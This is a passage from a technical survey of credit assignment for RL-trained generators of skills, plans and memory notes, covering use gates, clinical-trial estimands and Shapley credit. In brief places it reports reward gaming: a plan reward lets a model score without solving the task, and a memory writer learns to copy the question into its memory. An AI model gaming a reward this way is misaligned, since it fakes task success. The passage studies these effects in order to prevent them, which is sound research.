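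The control rate also matters because skills in the same group may be tested on different tasks, and a skill given an easy task would otherwise have an advantage. The training program uses the text of each skill to search for tasks it might suit, then tests the skill on one of the closest matches. The quality score is outside the gate, however, so a well-written skill receives some reward even if the agent ignores it.

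On three software benchmarks, the trained model's skills raised the coding agent's average pass rate by 11.0 points over no skills and by 5.1 points over the best competing method. These gains come from the whole method, which also includes the quality score and training on examples from a stronger model, so they don't show how much the gate contributed.

### Leaving unused edits out of the update

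A mask is especially useful when a generator makes many changes before it gets a reward. *EASE* (Xiong and Tan, September 2026) trains a curator, a model that adds, rewrites or deletes skills in a library after each task. The curator is a version of Qwen3-8B and learns with three frozen executors (Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-120B).

In training, an executor works through a stream of ten related ALFWorld tasks, starting with an empty library. It repeats the stream eight times, and the curator builds a separate library each time. Each stream gets one reward, which combines the average success on tasks two to ten with scores for valid edit commands, a compact library and well-written skills. These reward components come from an earlier method, *SkillOS* (2026).

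Every edit in a stream would normally get the same advantage, so a skill that no later task retrieved would get as much credit as one that caused a later task to succeed. EASE uses two gates to decide which edits to include in the update.

The first gate checks whether an edit could have affected a later task. Adding or rewriting a skill passes if a later task retrieves that skill. Deleting a skill passes if a later task would have retrieved it. EASE checks this by restoring the old version and repeating the library search, which doesn't require another executor run. If the curator changes the same skill again, the earlier edit gets no credit for tasks after that change.

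The second gate checks whether the executor behaved differently with skills than without them. For each training task and executor, the researchers record four reference runs without skills. They compare action sequences by edit distance, the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other. They then divide this number by the length of the longer sequence. If a reference run takes six actions and a run with skills takes the same six plus an unnecessary trip to the bedroom, the distance is 1/7, or about 0.14.

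Runs without skills also differ from each other by chance, so the method subtracts that variation:

$$D = \max\big(0,\; \overline{d}_{\text{skill, reference}} - \overline{d}_{\text{reference, reference}}\big)$$

The first average covers the distances from the run with skills to the four references, and the second covers the distances between pairs of references. An edit passes if $D$ is above 0.05 on at least one later task that meets the first gate's condition. If the two averages are 0.14 and 0.10, $D$ is 0.04 and that task doesn't count.

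This measure can miss useful skills. Suppose two of the four reference runs search the kitchen first, the other two search the bedroom first, and the two routes are a distance $\delta$ apart. Pairs of references are then $2\delta/3$ apart on average. If a skill makes the executor always search the kitchen first, its runs are on average only $\delta/2$ from the references, so $D$ is zero even though the skill has made the executor more reliable.

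Deletions have a similar problem. If the curator removes a harmful skill and the executor retrieves nothing in its place, the executor behaves again as it did without skills. Its runs then resemble the references, so a useful deletion can pass only by chance.

The gate can also admit edits that had no effect. Each task retrieves up to five skills, and $D$ measures their combined effect, so a useless skill can pass alongside an influential one. An edit also needs only one task above the threshold, so its probability of passing by chance grows with the number of tasks. If each task had a 20% probability of exceeding the threshold by chance, an edit with five tasks would pass 67% of the time.

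Xiong and Tan acknowledge that $D$ doesn't measure how much a particular edit contributed. They describe the gates as "approximate temporal attribution, rather than exact causal credit assignment".

The update then includes only the edits that pass. The program calculates the advantages from all eight streams before applying the mask, so the gates determine which edits are learned from, and the stream's reward determines whether those edits become more or less likely. The program averages over the admitted edits in each stream, so a single passing edit in one stream gets as much weight as nine passing edits combined in another. If no edit in a stream passes, the program leaves that stream out of the update.

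The mask also removes useful feedback. An excluded edit no longer receives direct credit for valid commands or good writing, and the last edit in every stream is always excluded because no task follows it. The researchers acknowledge both drawbacks.

They tested the gates by training curators without them and measuring success on 134 ALFWorld tasks:

- Removing both gates lowered the success rate by 4.8 to 6.5 points, depending on the executor.
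- Restoring the retrieval gate recovered 3.5 to 4.4 points.
- Adding the behavior gate to the retrieval gate gained another 1.3 to 2.1 points.
- A random mask that admitted the same share of edits did about as well as no gates.

The random mask is an important control because any mask reduces the number of edits in each update, which could affect training even if the choice of edits were arbitrary. The result suggests that the gain came from choosing the right edits.

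The evidence is stronger for the retrieval gate than for the behavior gate, which added only about two or three successful test tasks per executor. One curator's success rate varied by 3.3 points, or about four tasks, across six orderings of the same 120 tasks. The behavior gate helped all three executors, but confirming a difference this small would take repeated training runs.

The researchers also measured the value of individual edits by undoing them and rerunning the executor. On average, an edit by EASE raised ALFWorld success by 2.67 points, compared with 1.67 for SkillOS curators trained separately for each executor. The difference is six extra successes in 600 comparisons. Part of it comes from the running summary of the executor's recent behavior that EASE gives its curator, since removing this summary hurt results more than removing the gates did.

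EASE still needs four control runs per task and executor for its behavior gate. These runs don't depend on the skills, so EASE can save and reuse them. It uses only their actions, since their success rate would cancel out within a group.

### Paying for the plan only when the answer is right

A developer may also want to reward the quality of a plan directly. *ParaAgent* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes that reward depend on the answer. The method trains one small model, Qwen3-4B, to search for software tools, plan how to use them and carry out the plan. Each plan lists the tools, the order of the calls and which calls need the results of others.

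The training program checks these plans against a map of dependencies among about 50,000 tools. A plan scores 0.1 for listing only tools that the agent has found, 0.2 for stating the dependencies correctly and 0.2 for a valid order. It earns up to 0.5 more, in proportion to the share of planned calls that run successfully after the calls they depend on have succeeded. If the plan lists a tool the agent hasn't found, the whole score is zero.

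The program then multiplies the average plan score by the answer's reward, limited to between 0 and 1. A correct plan with half of its calls completed would score 0.75. If the answer's reward were 0.4, the plan's reward would be 0.30. If the answer's reward were 0, the plan's reward would also be 0.

Gating the plan score by the outcome is mathematically the same as gating the outcome by the plan score, because the product is the same. The rest of the reward does make a difference, and ParaAgent also rewards the answer separately. Suppose the plan score is 1 when the agent follows a good plan and 0 otherwise. The answer reward and the product then add up to 2 for a correct answer when the agent followed a good plan, 1 for a correct answer when it didn't, and 0 for any wrong answer, as with SAGE's bonus. Without the gate, a wrong answer would still earn 1 if the agent followed a good plan,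 as with a bonus for use alone. ParaAgent's actual advantages differ somewhat because it normalizes and weights the parts of the reward separately.

Yue and colleagues tested both versions, as well as one without any reward for plans. The table shows success rates on two tool-use benchmarks.

| Reward for plans | ToolBench | API-Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Only when the answer earns a reward | 49.7% | 24% |
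| Whatever the answer | 40.6% | 20% |
| None | 44.6% | 18% |

On ToolBench, rewarding plans regardless of the answer was worse than not rewarding them. Yue and colleagues explain that a plan can be consistent and still omit a tool the task needs, so the model can get the reward without solving the task. The API-Bank results are weak evidence on this, because the test has only 50 tasks and the two lower scores differ by one task.

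*EMBER* (2026) applies the same idea to memory notes. The writer must decide which evidence to keep before it receives the question. Its rewards include scores for keeping the relevant evidence and making it easy to find, which EMBER multiplies by the quality of the final answer. This prevents tidy but useless notes from earning credit after a wrong answer, but notes can still earn credit for an answer the model could have given without them.

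A gate that requires success also provides no learning signal when every attempt fails. *Plan Before Search* (2026) instead rewards a web-search agent's plan only when the agent's answer shares no words with the correct one. The reward depends on how closely the agent's later reasoning matches the plan's wording. If that reward were 0.2 for a followed plan, a success would earn 1 whether or not the agent followed its plan, while a failure would earn 0.2 if it did and 0 if it didn't. The agent could then learn to follow its plans, including wrong ones, even on tasks it never solves.

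## How a use gate changes what is being optimised

A use gate changes which artifacts earn the most reward. With some gates, a generator can learn to write artifacts that the executor follows more often but that help it less.

### Success, and success with use

Suppose the executor follows an artifact with probability $a$. Its success rate is $q_f$ when it follows the artifact and $q_i$ when it ignores it. The plain outcome reward then averages

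$$\mathbb{E}[R] = a\,q_f + (1-a)\,q_i$$

which is the probability of success. Let $U$ be 1 if the executor follows the artifact and 0 if it doesn't. Multiplying the outcome by $U$ removes the second term, because an ignored artifact earns zero:

$$\mathbb{E}[R\,U] = a\,q_f$$

This is the probability that the executor follows the artifact and succeeds.

An executor that completes a task 60% of the time without help might be given one of three plans. The vague plan says only to search carefully. The executor always follows it and still succeeds 60% of the time. The specific plan gives an order for searching the rooms. The executor follows it 70% of the time, succeeding in 80% of those runs and in 50% of the others. The executor also follows the distracting plan 70% of the time and succeeds in 80% of those runs. In the other runs, it starts on the plan, gives up and usually runs out of steps,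 so it succeeds only 10% of the time.

| Rule | Vague | Specific | Distracting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Bonus of 1 for success with use | 1.20 | 1.27 | 1.15 |
| Outcome multiplied by use | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Improvement multiplied by use | 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Mask | −0.03 | +0.12 | +0.12 |

The first four rows show the average reward. The last row shows the average advantage that remains after masking, assuming the three plans are equally common.

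Multiplying the outcome by use gives the vague plan a higher score (0.60) than the specific plan (0.56), even though the specific plan raises success by 11 points and the vague plan doesn't raise it at all.

The last three rules don't distinguish the specific plan from the distracting one, because the two differ only in runs that the gate discards. Multiplying the improvement by use, as CODESKILL does, ranks the specific plan correctly, and so does a mask. But both also rank the distracting plan, which lowers success by a point, above the vague one, because they leave out any harm an artifact does when the executor abandons it.

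The bonus ranks all three plans correctly because it keeps the full outcome reward. With a bonus of $\lambda$, the vague plan earns $0.60 + 0.60\lambda$ and the specific one earns $0.71 + 0.56\lambda$. The specific plan ranks higher at SAGE's bonus of 1, but the vague plan would rank higher if $\lambda$ exceeded 2.75.

### When the executor follows only on easy tasks

An executor may use artifacts mostly on easier tasks, as in Cho and Park's experiments, which can make a useless artifact look helpful. Suppose half of the tasks are easy, with a 90% success rate, and half are hard, with a 30% success rate. An executor follows a useless artifact on the easy tasks and ignores it on the hard ones. Its success rate is 90% when it follows the artifact and 60% overall. The overall rate would also be 60% without the artifact, so the artifact has no effect.

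A use gate can build this error into training. Another artifact might raise success on the hard tasks from 30% to 45%, with the executor following it only there. Overall success would rise to 67.5%, yet multiplying the outcome by use would give this artifact an average score of 0.225 (half of 0.45) and the useless one 0.45. Comparing artifacts only within the same task doesn't fix this for a generator that writes in one style for every task, because the useless style scores 0.90 higher on easy tasks and only 0.45 lower on hard ones.

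Subtracting each task's unaided success rate before multiplying by use fixes this case, because the useless artifact then averages 0 and the useful one 0.075. Subtracting the overall rate of 60% for every task would still favour the useless artifact, which would average 0.15, while the useful one would average −0.075.

### The same problem in clinical trials

Patients in a drug trial don't always take the drug, so medical researchers have to decide which effect they want to measure. *Estimand frameworks for causal inference in clinical research and regulatory decision making* (Hernán, Stensrud and colleagues, 2026) describes two main choices. The intention-to-treat effect is the effect of assigning patients to a treatment, whether or not they take it. The per-protocol effect is what the effect would be if every patient followed the assigned treatment.

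Uplift corresponds to the intention-to-treat effect, since it measures the effect of giving the executor an artifact, whatever the executor does with it. Hernán and colleagues argue that the intention-to-treat effect correctly measures the effect of assignment, although some researchers call it biased because it shrinks when patients don't take the drug. Similarly, 11 points is the right figure for the effect of giving this executor the specific plan, even though the executor ignores the plan in 30% of runs.

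Comparing only the patients who complied is a common but mistaken way to estimate the per-protocol effect, because those patients may have been healthier to begin with. The standard example is the Coronary Drug Project, a trial in men who had survived a heart attack. In 1980, its researchers reported that men who took their placebo pills regularly were more likely to survive than men who didn't, even after adjusting for many measures of health. The placebo had no active ingredient, so taking it was probably a sign of better health, much as following the useless artifact was a sign of an easy task.

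Later methods largely removed the gap. *Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project* (Murray and Hernán, 2018) reanalyzed the 2,787 men in the placebo group. An earlier reanalysis by the same authors had reduced the five-year survival gap from 10.9 points to 2.5, and the new main estimate was 0.01 points, with a wide 95% confidence interval of −12.2 to 13.2. The adjustment used 39 measurements taken at the start of the trial, most of which were repeated at visits every four months. A similar adjustment could fail for plans, because an executor's log may not record why the executor followed or ignored a plan.

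The trials also show why a use check must take account of what the artifact requires. If a protocol requires patients to stop taking a drug when it causes serious side effects, a patient who stops for that reason has followed the protocol, but one who stops because he dislikes his doctor has not. Likewise, if a plan calls for an agent to leave the kitchen when the cupboards are locked, an agent that leaves for that reason has followed the plan. A check that only counted completed steps would wrongly mark the agent down.

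### The effect on those who comply

Another way to handle noncompliance is to estimate the effect on compliers, the people who would take the treatment if assigned to it and would not take it otherwise. Papazoglou, Waddingham and Young (2025), in *Estimating the Complier Average Causal Effect in Randomised Controlled Trials with Non-Compliance*, explain the standard method. It divides the intention-to-treat effect by the difference in the share of people who take the treatment:

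$$\text{complier average causal effect} = \frac{\text{difference in average outcome}}{\text{difference in share treated}}$$

The method depends on five assumptions:

- The trial assigns people at random.
- One person's treatment doesn't affect another person's outcome.
- Assignment affects the outcome only through the treatment a person takes.
- Assignment changes how many people take the treatment.
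- Nobody does the opposite of what the trial assigns.

For the specific plan, the effect on compliers is 0.11 / 0.70, or about 16 points. Comparing the runs that followed the plan with those that didn't would give 30 points. The 16-point estimate assumes that no executor follows the plan without receiving it. That is certain if following means opening a file, but if it means taking matching actions, the developer has to score the control runs for adherence too.

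The third assumption is doubtful for artifacts, because a plan can distract an executor that doesn't follow it. The same success rates fit two explanations. If the assumption holds, the runs that ignored the specific plan would also have succeeded 50% of the time without it, and following it raised the success rate by 16 points. But those runs might have succeeded 60% of the time without it, in which case reading the plan and then ignoring it lowered their success rate by 10 points, and following it raised the success rate by 20 points.

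Partial compliance can also bias the formula's estimate. Papazoglou and colleagues simulated trials of a treatment that lowers blood pressure by 5 mmHg on average. In one scenario, participants with lower blood pressure never took it. When the others took either all of the treatment or none, the true effect on compliers was a fall of 5.51 mmHg. The formula gave 5.52, and comparing only those who complied gave 4.95. When participants could take part of the treatment, the true effect was 5.00, but the formula gave 5.55 and the comparison gave 4.73. Executors often carry out only part of a plan, so an estimate based on a fractional adherence score could be biased in the same way.

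Even a perfect estimate of this effect would make a poor reward. If an executor follows an artifact in only 5% of runs and gains 40 points in those, the effect on compliers is 40 points, but the uplift across all runs is only 2 points. The estimate is more useful for diagnosis, because it can help show whether an artifact has low uplift because executors ignore it or because following it doesn't help.

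### Where the parallel breaks

A trainer can restart the same task with the same frozen executor as often as the budget allows, whereas a clinical trial can't take a patient back to the start and withhold the drug. Si and colleagues and Han and colleagues both use such restarts to compare runs with and without an artifact on a single task. In the example with easy and hard tasks, this comparison would show that the useless artifact has no effect on either kind, without the trainer needing to know why the executor followed it.

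A trainer can sometimes also make the executor follow the artifact. Oota and colleagues built executors that carry out a fixed list of steps, which comes close to measuring a per-protocol effect directly, although the executors' different prompts may also affect the result.

Bias can do more harm in training than in a drug trial. A drug stays the same throughout a trial, so a biased analysis only gives a wrong estimate of its effect. A generator changes what it writes in response to the reward, so if the reward overvalues vague plans, training will make it write more of them.

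### Using information from the future

Nobody knows whether the executor will follow an artifact until after the generator has written it. Reinforcement learning research has established when training can use such later information without bias.

Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of Alice, who joins a soccer game with children she has never met. She plays badly, but her teammate Megan turns out to be very good and wins the game for them. Ordinary training would reinforce everything Alice did. They instead raise the baseline once Megan's ability is known, so the win is expected and Alice gets little credit. This is fair because Alice's play had no effect on how good Megan was.

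Let $\Phi$ be information from later in the run, and let $V(x,\Phi)$ be the average reward for task $x$ given that information. Mesnard and colleagues prove that subtracting $V(x,\Phi)$ from the reward leaves the expected gradient unchanged if $\Phi$ is independent of the action, given the situation in which the agent acts. The variance of the advantage is also no higher than with an ordinary baseline. For a generator, the action is writing the artifact. The place where a simulator happened to put a mug meets the independence condition, but whether the executor followed the plan usually doesn't, because that depends partly on what the plan says.

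Breaking the condition can remove the whole learning signal. Suppose plans A and B are equally common, and both lead to success 80% of the time when the executor follows them and 40% when it doesn't. The executor follows A 90% of the time and B 10%, so A succeeds in 76% of runs and B in 44%. A baseline that takes use into account subtracts 0.8 from the reward in runs that followed the plan and 0.4 in the others. The average advantage is then zero for both plans, so training doesn't favour A even though it succeeds 32 percentage points more often.

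Mesnard and colleagues found the same problem in a simple test where an agent picked a number and received a noisy reward, along with feedback that reflected both the noise and the agent's choice. Their method trains the baseline to use information about the noise but not about the choice. When they weakened the restriction on using information about the choice, performance fell sharply.

They also give a correction for information that does depend on the action. It multiplies the baseline by

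$$\frac{\pi(z \mid x)}{P(z \mid x, \Phi)}$$

which is the probability of writing the artifact divided by its probability once $\Phi$ is known. In the example, this gives A an average advantage of +0.16 and B −0.16, exactly their distances from the overall success rate of 60%. But the correction can add a lot of noise. In the rare runs where the executor follows B, the corrected baseline is 4.0, although the reward is never more than 1.

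A mask deletes parts of the update instead of subtracting a baseline, and if what it deletes depends on what the model wrote, the expected update can change. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *MRC-MMAgent* about a model that plays several roles. As a solver, it searches for evidence and answers a question about an image. As an inspector, it accepts the answer or sends it back for another attempt. They show that masking leaves the expected update unchanged only if the deleted parts would have averaged zero.

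To test this, the researchers trained a version that updated only the role judged responsible for an error. For example, if the solver was right but the inspector rejected its answer, only the inspector's text entered the update. The training reward dropped substantially, and the model made fewer tool calls. They think this happened because useful searches lost credit whenever the inspector made a mistake, while searches in failed attempts could still be penalized.

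### Why use a gate anyway

A gate introduces no bias if the artifact's content can't affect whether the executor uses it. Suppose the generator writes a skill's text but not its name, and the executor sees only the name before deciding whether to open the skill. If the executor opens it in 20% of runs, the text can't have affected the other 80%, so updates from those runs are pure noise. Masking those updates leaves the average update unchanged and removes about 80% of its variance, so training needs about a fifth as many rollouts for the same precision.

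The last edit in an EASE stream is also safe to mask, since it can't have affected the success rate. Masking other edits can weaken the training signal, because a skill's wording affects whether later tasks retrieve it. Suppose one wording is easy to find and leads to 70% success, while another is never retrieved and leaves success at 60%. If the two are equally common, their advantages are +0.05 and −0.05 without the mask, and +0.05 and 0 with it. Training still moves toward the better wording, but with half the signal.

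This kind of bias can be worth accepting. Xiong and Tan's gates improved results by several points, while a random mask of the same size did not. The role mask in *MRC-MMAgent* did harm. One likely reason is that EASE mostly drops edits that had no chance to affect later tasks, while the role mask dropped text that did affect the answer. Discarding whole rollouts involves a similar trade-off. It can save computation but also change the distribution of data the model learns from (Gholipour, 2026, *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*).

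Other methods are biased by design. *Hindsight-Privileged RLVR* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's predictions for each token with and without knowledge of how the attempt continued and ended, then gives larger updates to tokens whose predictions change more. The researchers acknowledge that these weights depend on the attempt itself, so the method no longer optimizes the plain expected reward. It uses one rollout per task, compared with eight for GRPO, and it trained Qwen3-8B 1.2 to 2.3 times as fast over the same number of steps. It was more accurate than GRPO on math but less accurate on code and ALFWorld, though these results come from only one training run per method.

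A designer may also want success with use for its own sake. If people have to approve a plan before an agent acts, a success that ignored the plan is worth less to them than one that followed it. Similarly, an international guideline for clinical trials from 2019 allows researchers to handle an event such as stopping treatment by making it part of the outcome, which is then called a composite variable. Multiplying success by use does the same. The product measures success with use, which is what the designer chose to measure, so it is no longer a biased measure of success.

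A bonus lets the designer choose how much weight to give use, and reduce that weight if rewarding use lowers performance too much. The gated reward won't show that loss, so the designer also has to test the finished generator on plain success.

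## Dividing credit among many artifacts and over time

An agent's memory can hold hundreds of notes written at different times, and a single task may depend on several of them. *Hindsight Memory-PRM* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, August 2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to take notes on long conversations for a frozen model that later answers questions about them. The note-taker decided about 37 times per session whether to write a new note, add to an old one or do nothing. In nearly half of the groups of rollouts, every rollout got the same score on the questions, so the note-taker could learn nothing from the scores.

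Even when the scores differ, the effect of a single decision is hard to detect in the total. Suppose the result is the sum of $K$ contributions that vary independently and by similar amounts. The signal from one decision, relative to the noise from all of them, is then proportional to $1/\sqrt{K}$, so the number of rollouts needed to measure it is proportional to $K$. By this estimate, a session with 37 decisions needs 37 times as many rollouts as a session with one.

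### Notes that never reach the executor

Credit is easiest to assign when no search ever retrieves a note. The note can't have affected any answer, so it gets zero credit, and deleting it would leave every prompt unchanged. Jia and colleagues logged every path by which a note could reach a model, much as EASE's first gate checks whether a later task retrieved an edited skill. They then deleted each kind of note and repeated the exam.

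| Notes deleted | Share of all notes | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Never retrieved | 74.6% | −0.1 |
| Retrieved, but not cited in an answer | 18.2% | −1.9 |
| Cited in an answer | 7.2% | −12.4 |

The 0.1-point change in the first row is noise from the judge, since the prompts were identical. But a note that gets zero credit on the exam could still help with other questions. A note about a friend's nut allergy has no value until somebody asks what to cook, so an exam with few questions will give no credit to many notes that would have helped later.

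An artifact that reaches the executor may still have no effect. *MemCredit* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) restarted ALFWorld from the same state with and without a given memory in the agent's context. In 86.9% of 1,041 comparisons, the memory made no measurable difference. The average benefit was 0.176 when the agent had run into a failure and 0.029 otherwise. A memory's similarity to the current situation was almost unrelated to its benefit (a correlation of −0.01), although most memory systems search by similarity.

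### Two notes with the same fact

Suppose notes A and B both give the location of the only clean mug. The executor succeeds 50% of the time with neither note and 80% of the time with one or both. Removing A while keeping B leaves the success rate at 80%, so A gets zero credit, and so does B. A clean-up rule that deleted every note with zero credit would delete both and lower the success rate to 50%.

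The Shapley value, which *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* applies to an agent's actions, avoids this by averaging over the orders in which the notes could have been added. If A comes first, it raises the success rate by 30 points and B adds nothing. If B comes first, B gets the 30 points and A gets none. Each note averages 15, and the two credits add up to the 30 points that the notes provide together. For a set $N$ of $n$ notes, with $v(S)$ as the success rate when the executor has the notes in $S$, the credit for note $i$ is

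$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the notes in $S$ come before note $i$.

An exact calculation requires the success rate for every subset of notes. Ten notes have 1,024 subsets, and 37 have about 137 billion. Sampling orders at random takes less computation, but a single order of 37 notes still requires 38 success rates. With 20 orders and eight rollouts for each rate, one task would take about 6,000 rollouts.

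The Shapley value also doesn't show whether a note is safe to delete. Suppose instead that note A gives the room and note B gives the code to the cupboard, and the executor succeeds 80% of the time with both notes but only 50% with one or neither. Removing either note now lowers the success rate by 30 points, so crediting each note with the drop its removal causes gives 60 points of credit for a 30-point gain. The Shapley value is again 15 points each, as it was for the duplicates, although one of the duplicates is safe to delete and neither of these notes is.

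The Shapley value is also not clearly the right reward for a generator. If B copies A, the Shapley value still gives B 15 points, so the generator earns credit for copying. Crediting notes in the order they were written gives A the full 30 points and B nothing, which discourages copies. When Jia and colleagues label old notes to train a scoring model, they similarly credit the first note that contains a given fact and mark down later copies. This matters because 34% of the example notes they started from rephrased something already stored.

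Guo and colleagues measure each memory's effect alongside different random selections of other memories. They use these measurements to train a small model that predicts how much a memory would add to those already in the context, instead of averaging the results into one credit per memory. They then use the predictions to build the context one memory at a time. A copy loses its value once the original is in the context. With 500 tokens of memory, the agent completed 116 of 134 ALFWorld tasks, compared with 88 when it retrieved memories by keyword. The researchers acknowledge that this procedure can miss memories that help only in combination. In the cupboard example, neither note adds anything to an empty context, so the procedure would select neither.

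### Subtracting what earlier notes already provided

Some agents keep a single short memory and rewrite it after each new piece of text. A good result after the latest rewrite may be due to something an earlier rewrite recorded. Tang, Liu and Sarabi (2026), in *Learning What to Remember*, call this inherited utility, and their method subtracts it.

The writer, a Qwen3-8B model, reads a scientific paper in chunks of 1,024 tokens and carries forward at most 256 tokens of memory. A frozen Qwen3-14B reader uses the memory and one chunk to extract the paper's methods, tasks, datasets and metrics, and the links between them. One paper introduces an algorithm called OHEM and mentions the dataset PASCAL VOC 2007 in its opening chunk. Three chunks later, the text mentions OHEM and a software framework called Caffe, but not the dataset. The reader correctly linked OHEM to PASCAL VOC 2007 when it had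 the memory, but produced two wrong links to Caffe without it.

Let $F_{t,j}$ be the reader's score on chunk $j$ with the memory as it stood after rewrite $t$. The gain from rewrite $t$ compares the new memory with the old one on the current chunk and all later ones:

$$MG_t = \sum_{j=t}^{N} \big(F_{t,j} - F_{t-1,j}\big)$$

Training weights each rewrite by its own gain plus the gains of all later rewrites, because the memory it leaves affects what they can do. Most of the terms cancel in this sum, which leaves

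$$G_t = \sum_{k=t}^{N} F_{k,k} \;-\; \sum_{j=t}^{N} F_{t-1,j}$$

The first sum is the score the reader gets from here on, and the second is the score it would have got if the memory had stayed as it was before rewrite $t$. Suppose a paper has three chunks and the reader scores 0.4 on each with an empty memory. The first rewrite records a dataset that raises the score on the third chunk to 0.7, and the other two rewrites change nothing.

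| Rewrite | Score from here on | Score with the old memory | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: records the dataset | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| 2: no change | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0 |
| 3: no change | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |

Without the subtraction, the third rewrite would get 0.7 for doing nothing.

The old memory exists before the rewrite, so subtracting its score leaves the expected gradient unchanged, like the control rates discussed earlier. A shared control rate cancels within a GRPO group, but the old memory's score generally wouldn't, because each rollout has its own old memory after the first rewrite. Tang and colleagues use one rollout per paper and compare its credit with a running average for the same position.

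The subtraction reduced the variance of an untrained writer's gradient by 24.9% (95% confidence interval 6.4% to 42.6%). In training, only the full method consistently beat using no memory on both extraction tasks. The version with the same objective but no subtraction didn't. The next table gives F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines the share of extracted items that are correct with the share of correct items that the reader found.

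| Memory given to the reader | Average length | Entities | Links |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.0 | 18.0 |
| From the untrained writer | 202 tokens | 37.8 | 15.5 |
| From the trained writer | 43 tokens | 51.3 | 26.5 |

The method requires the reader to score each old memory on many later chunks, which means 35 readings instead of seven for a paper with seven scored chunks. Tang and colleagues estimate that training on a paper of average length still takes about half as much compute as GRPO with eight rollouts, but that their method needs more compute than GRPO beyond about 16,000 tokens. The method also needs correct answers for the individual chunks, which few agent tasks provide.

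When two rewrites help only in combination, the gain $MG_t$ goes entirely to the second, as the researchers acknowledge. The first still receives credit for it through $G_t$, but so does every other rewrite before the second, including useless ones.

### Scoring a memory by the likelihood of the answer

A task with only one correct answer at the end can still give a graded score for every rewrite, because a program can measure how probable the model finds that answer. Yan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *HiMPO*, released in June 2026, use this to train a search agent that rewrites its memory, reasons and calls a tool at each step. One model does all three, so there is no frozen executor. Let $S_t(m)$ be the average log-probability per token that the model gives to the correct answer when it sees the task, the latest tool result and memory $m$. The raw credit for a rewrite is

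$$\Delta_t = S_t(m_t) - S_t(m_{t-1})$$

This separates some memory errors from tool errors. If a tool returns false evidence and the memory repeats it, the model sees that evidence with either memory, so $\Delta_t$ stays near zero. But recording a true fact that the tool has just returned should also earn little credit, and omitting it should lose little, because the fact is still in view. The raw credit therefore mainly rewards keeping or reorganizing older facts. Tang and colleagues avoid this problem by also testing each memory on later chunks, when the original text is no longer in view.

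HiMPO then asks whether the rewrite looks relevant in hindsight. It adds the correct answer to the prompt and measures how likely the model would have been to write this memory, compared with the memories from other rollouts at the same step. Writing $\log \rho_t$ for that difference and $\hat{\Delta}_t$ for the raw credit standardized within the group, the memory's advantage is

$$A_t = \sigma\big(\beta\,\mathrm{sgn}(\hat{\Delta}_t)\log\rho_t\big)\,\hat{\Delta}_t$$

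where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a weight between 0 and 1. The program normally adjusts $\beta$ so that a memory one standard deviation more relevant than average keeps 80% of a positive credit, and one that is equally far below average keeps 20%. For negative credits, the weights are reversed.

Two further rules stabilize training. Rewrites in successful rollouts can't receive negative memory credit, and each rewrite gets half its own credit plus half the smoothed credit of the next one. Credits of 0, 0 and 1 become 0.25, 0.5 and 1, so an early note gets the same share whether it prepared for a later one or did nothing.

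The researchers removed these parts one after another and averaged exact-match accuracy over three question-answering tasks and three training runs.

| Version | 4B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 37.1% | 49.8% |
| Without the two stabilizing rules | 35.7% | 48.1% |
| Also without the hindsight filter | 33.5% | 47.3% |
| Outcome reward only | 31.2% | 43.1% |

Comparing each memory with the previous one accounts for the largest share of the gain at 7B, and about as much as the filter at 4B.

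It is less clear whether the credit identifies the rewrites that mattered. In 250 rollouts, Yan and colleagues undid one rewrite, let the agent continue and measured how much F1 fell. Undoing the rewrite with the highest credit lowered F1 by 3.0 points, compared with 1.1 for a random rewrite and 0.3 for the one with the lowest credit. The losses follow the order of the credit, but their confidence intervals overlap, and the correlation between credit and effect was only 0.16.

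The paper describes two ways the filter fails. It can cut the credit of a note that records something needed for a later search in words far from the final answer, because knowing the answer doesn't make that note more likely. It can also pass on an error when a note copies a wrong name that resembles the right one, because the resemblance raises both the answer's likelihood and the note's apparent relevance. The method also can't remove all the blame from a faithful note in a failed rollout, because memory tokens still receive the ordinary outcome advantage on top of their own.

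### Successful rollouts only

Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *InfoMem*, also released in June 2026, score only the final memory. Their agent, a Qwen2.5-1.5B model, reads a long document in chunks and answers from its memory alone. The score is the increase in the correct answer's average log-probability when the model has the memory:

$$g_i = \frac{1}{|y^*|}\big[\log P(y^* \mid x, M_i) - \log P(y^* \mid x, \varnothing)\big]$$

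where $x$ is the question, $y^*$ the correct answer and $M_i$ the final memory of rollout $i$. The program standardizes this score among the successful rollouts for the same question and adds a fifth of it to their reward. A failed rollout gets zero, however good its memory.

If at least two rollouts succeed, the term without memory cancels, as a shared control rate does, so InfoMem ranks successful memories by how probable they make the answer. A lucky success with a poor memory gets less credit than other successes, but usually more than a failure with an excellent memory.

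The extra score helps most when every rollout succeeds, because the outcome alone then provides no training signal. Accuracy rose from 16.4% with outcome-only training to 19.5% with the extra score on CorpusQA, which asks questions about document collections, and from 10.0% to 12.8% on LongMemEval, which tests memory of long conversations. These gains are 10 and 14 more correct answers, respectively, and each method had one training run on 512 examples.

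Han and colleagues also tried scoring the memories of failed rollouts, either alone or along with those of successful ones. Both versions improved at first and then collapsed. In the researchers' view, this happened because a failed rollout reflects errors in choosing evidence and answering as well as the quality of the memory. Another likely cause is that InfoMem applies the reward to every token, so rewarding a good memory would also reinforce a wrong answer that followed it. HiMPO, which scores failed rollouts without collapsing, applies its extra credit only to the memory.

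The score also has to depend on the answer. When the agent was rewarded for memories that made the question more probable, it learned to copy the question into its memory.

### Credit from observation and from intervention

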